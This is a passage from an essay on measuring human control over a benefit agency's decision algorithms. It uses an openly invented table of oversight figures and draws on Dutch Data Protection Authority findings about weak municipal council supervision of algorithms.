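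A survey would be more useful if it measured whether people can tell good systems from bad ones. Researchers could show residents two fictitious decisions, one sound and one with a visible error, and report the difference in trust. General trust is a poor guide to what people will accept in a particular case. In 2025, only 7% of respondents would let AI alone decide whether to stop someone's benefit.

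### Eight figures for one agency

The benefit agency that receives 10,000 applications a month could measure control directly, using two figures each for applicants, caseworkers, the agency itself and the council that oversees it. These are invented results for two years.

| Who should have control | Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Typical wait to speak to someone who can change a refusal | 9 working days | 2 working days |
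| Applicant | Contested refusals that the agency changed | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 486 of 2,700 (18%) |
| Caseworker | Planted errors caught | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Caseworker | Overrides that colleagues agreed with on a second look | 42 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Agency | Files decided correctly in a rehearsal without the software | 46 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Agency | Time needed to stop refusals and list everyone a fault affected | 3 days | 5 hours |
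| Council | Algorithms affecting residents that the agency had reported to it | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Council | Independent investigations of these algorithms | None | None |

The agency could truthfully announce that four figures had clearly improved. The caseworkers do seem to have improved. They caught 20 percentage points more of the planted errors (95% interval roughly 6 to 34), and colleagues agreed with about as many of their overrides as before, so they weren't rejecting outputs indiscriminately.

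But the same caseworkers did worse without the software, and the drop from 46 to 37 is too large to put down to chance. Perhaps a new screen now leads them straight to the relevant pay slip, so they check the computer better but have forgotten where to look on their own. Or many of them may be new and have never worked without the software. The agency should find out who made the 13 mistakes. If they were mostly new staff, it should teach them the whole job. If experienced staff made them too, all staff should practise on more files without the software. Until then, the agency is more vulnerable to an outage than it was a year ago.

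The share of contested refusals that the agency changed is the hardest figure to interpret. It fell from 30% to 18%, but the number of people who got a refusal changed rose from 360 to 486. The shorter wait may have encouraged more people to call, including many whose refusal was correct. The team that handles objections may also have become stricter. To find out, colleagues could recheck 50 of the upheld refusals. The agency shouldn't set a target for this share, because a figure near zero suggests that objecting is pointless and a very high one suggests that the first decisions are bad.

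Combining the eight figures into one score would also be a mistake, since a shorter telephone queue would then make up for a failed rehearsal. It is safer to set a minimum for every measure except the share of changed refusals.

### What councils need to see

All of the figures so far come from the agency itself, and its directors have an interest in how they look. *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, a February 2025 paper by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens for the Dutch Senate, describes a cycle that would involve people outside the agency. Elected representatives set limits on the government's use of algorithms. The government stays within them and reports which algorithms it uses without being asked. Audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists investigate independently, and the representatives use their findings to adjust the limits.

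In the fruit picker's municipality, the council might decide that no algorithm may refuse assistance without a caseworker. The municipal executive would present the eight figures every spring, and the local audit office would repeat some of the tests. The council could then vote on whether to keep the risk model. It could also make a bad decision, such as checking seasonal workers more often because they are unpopular, so courts and regulators still have to protect individuals.

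This cycle barely functions in Dutch municipalities. In spring 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority surveyed 85 municipal organisations, 35 local audit offices and 27 councillors. Only 28% of the municipal organisations were sure they had an overview of their algorithms, and 11% had received findings or recommendations about them from a supervisory body in the previous three years. One official wondered whether involving the council would become a legal duty.

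About three quarters of the 27 councillors who answered said that councils don't discuss algorithms, and a similar share thought that their council could not supervise them properly. More than half blamed low priority, unfamiliarity with how the systems work, and a lack of knowledge. One wrote that "there is too little knowledge to ask good questions", and another asked for a list of sample questions. The respondents are a tiny share of the country's councillors and are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the average council may know even less.

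A list of sample questions could include these:

- Which algorithms affect decisions about residents, and which of them did the council not know about last year?
- What kinds of planted errors did caseworkers miss?
- How long do people wait before they reach someone who can change a decision?
- When did staff last do the work without the software, and what went wrong?
- What have you stopped or changed because of these figures?

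One municipality already adds a paragraph to its council proposals that names any algorithm it used to prepare the proposal or will use to carry it out. This takes little effort and informs the council while it can still reject the proposal. Members of parliament can also miss the use of algorithms, because some appear in tax or welfare policies that a committee for digital affairs may never discuss. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore wants members of such committees to share what they know with colleagues.

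Independent checks are harder to fund. Fewer than one in ten local audit offices had published research on algorithms in the previous five years, although more than half considered themselves competent to do it. One had €30,000 a year for all its investigations. The authority wants a legal duty to audit risky algorithms, including those that fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI, and it has suggested national or regional centres of expertise. Britain's Alan Turing Institute is similar. In 2021 it helped the London borough of Camden and its residents draw up a vision for using data.

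### What measuring costs, and how to keep it honest

The agency in the table would need about 300 hours a year to produce its figures. Half of that goes to the planted-error test: 50 hours to write 100 files, 67 for two caseworkers to agree on the right answers, and 33 to review the files. Taking a second look at 50 overrides and 50 upheld refusals takes 33 hours, and a rehearsal with 50 files that a colleague checks takes another 33. The remaining 84 hours or so go to timing calls, practising an emergency stop and reporting to the council. The agency spends 12,000 hours a year on reviews, so measuring adds 2.5%.

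A small municipality can't easily scale this down, because it needs just as many planted errors to get an equally precise result. If it has one caseworker with 1,500 hours a year for reviews, the 300 hours would take a fifth of her time. Municipalities that use the same software could share a set of test files and combine their results. They would learn how well reviewers as a group catch that software's mistakes, but not how well a particular caseworker does.

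Any of these measures can lose its value once managers depend on it for a bonus or good publicity. An agency could plant errors that are easy to spot, choose its best staff for the rehearsal, or hire a call centre that answers within a minute but can't change anything. The motion on the algorithm register had a milder version of this problem, because a ministry can fill a register without giving anyone more control.

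The best protection is to let someone else run the tests. The audit office could choose the planted errors, set the day of the rehearsal, and draw the files for the second look. Its budget may allow only one of these each year, but the agency wouldn't know which one to prepare for. The council should also avoid rewarding high scores. If directors expect praise for a detection rate of 90%, they will want easy tests. They have less reason to cheat if a poor result brings extra staff or a repair.

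Some results still need firm consequences, or a director can ignore them for years. The council could decide in advance that if caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors, the agency must stop using the risk model for refusals until the caseworkers pass a new test. The agency in the table would have fallen below that threshold in the first year.
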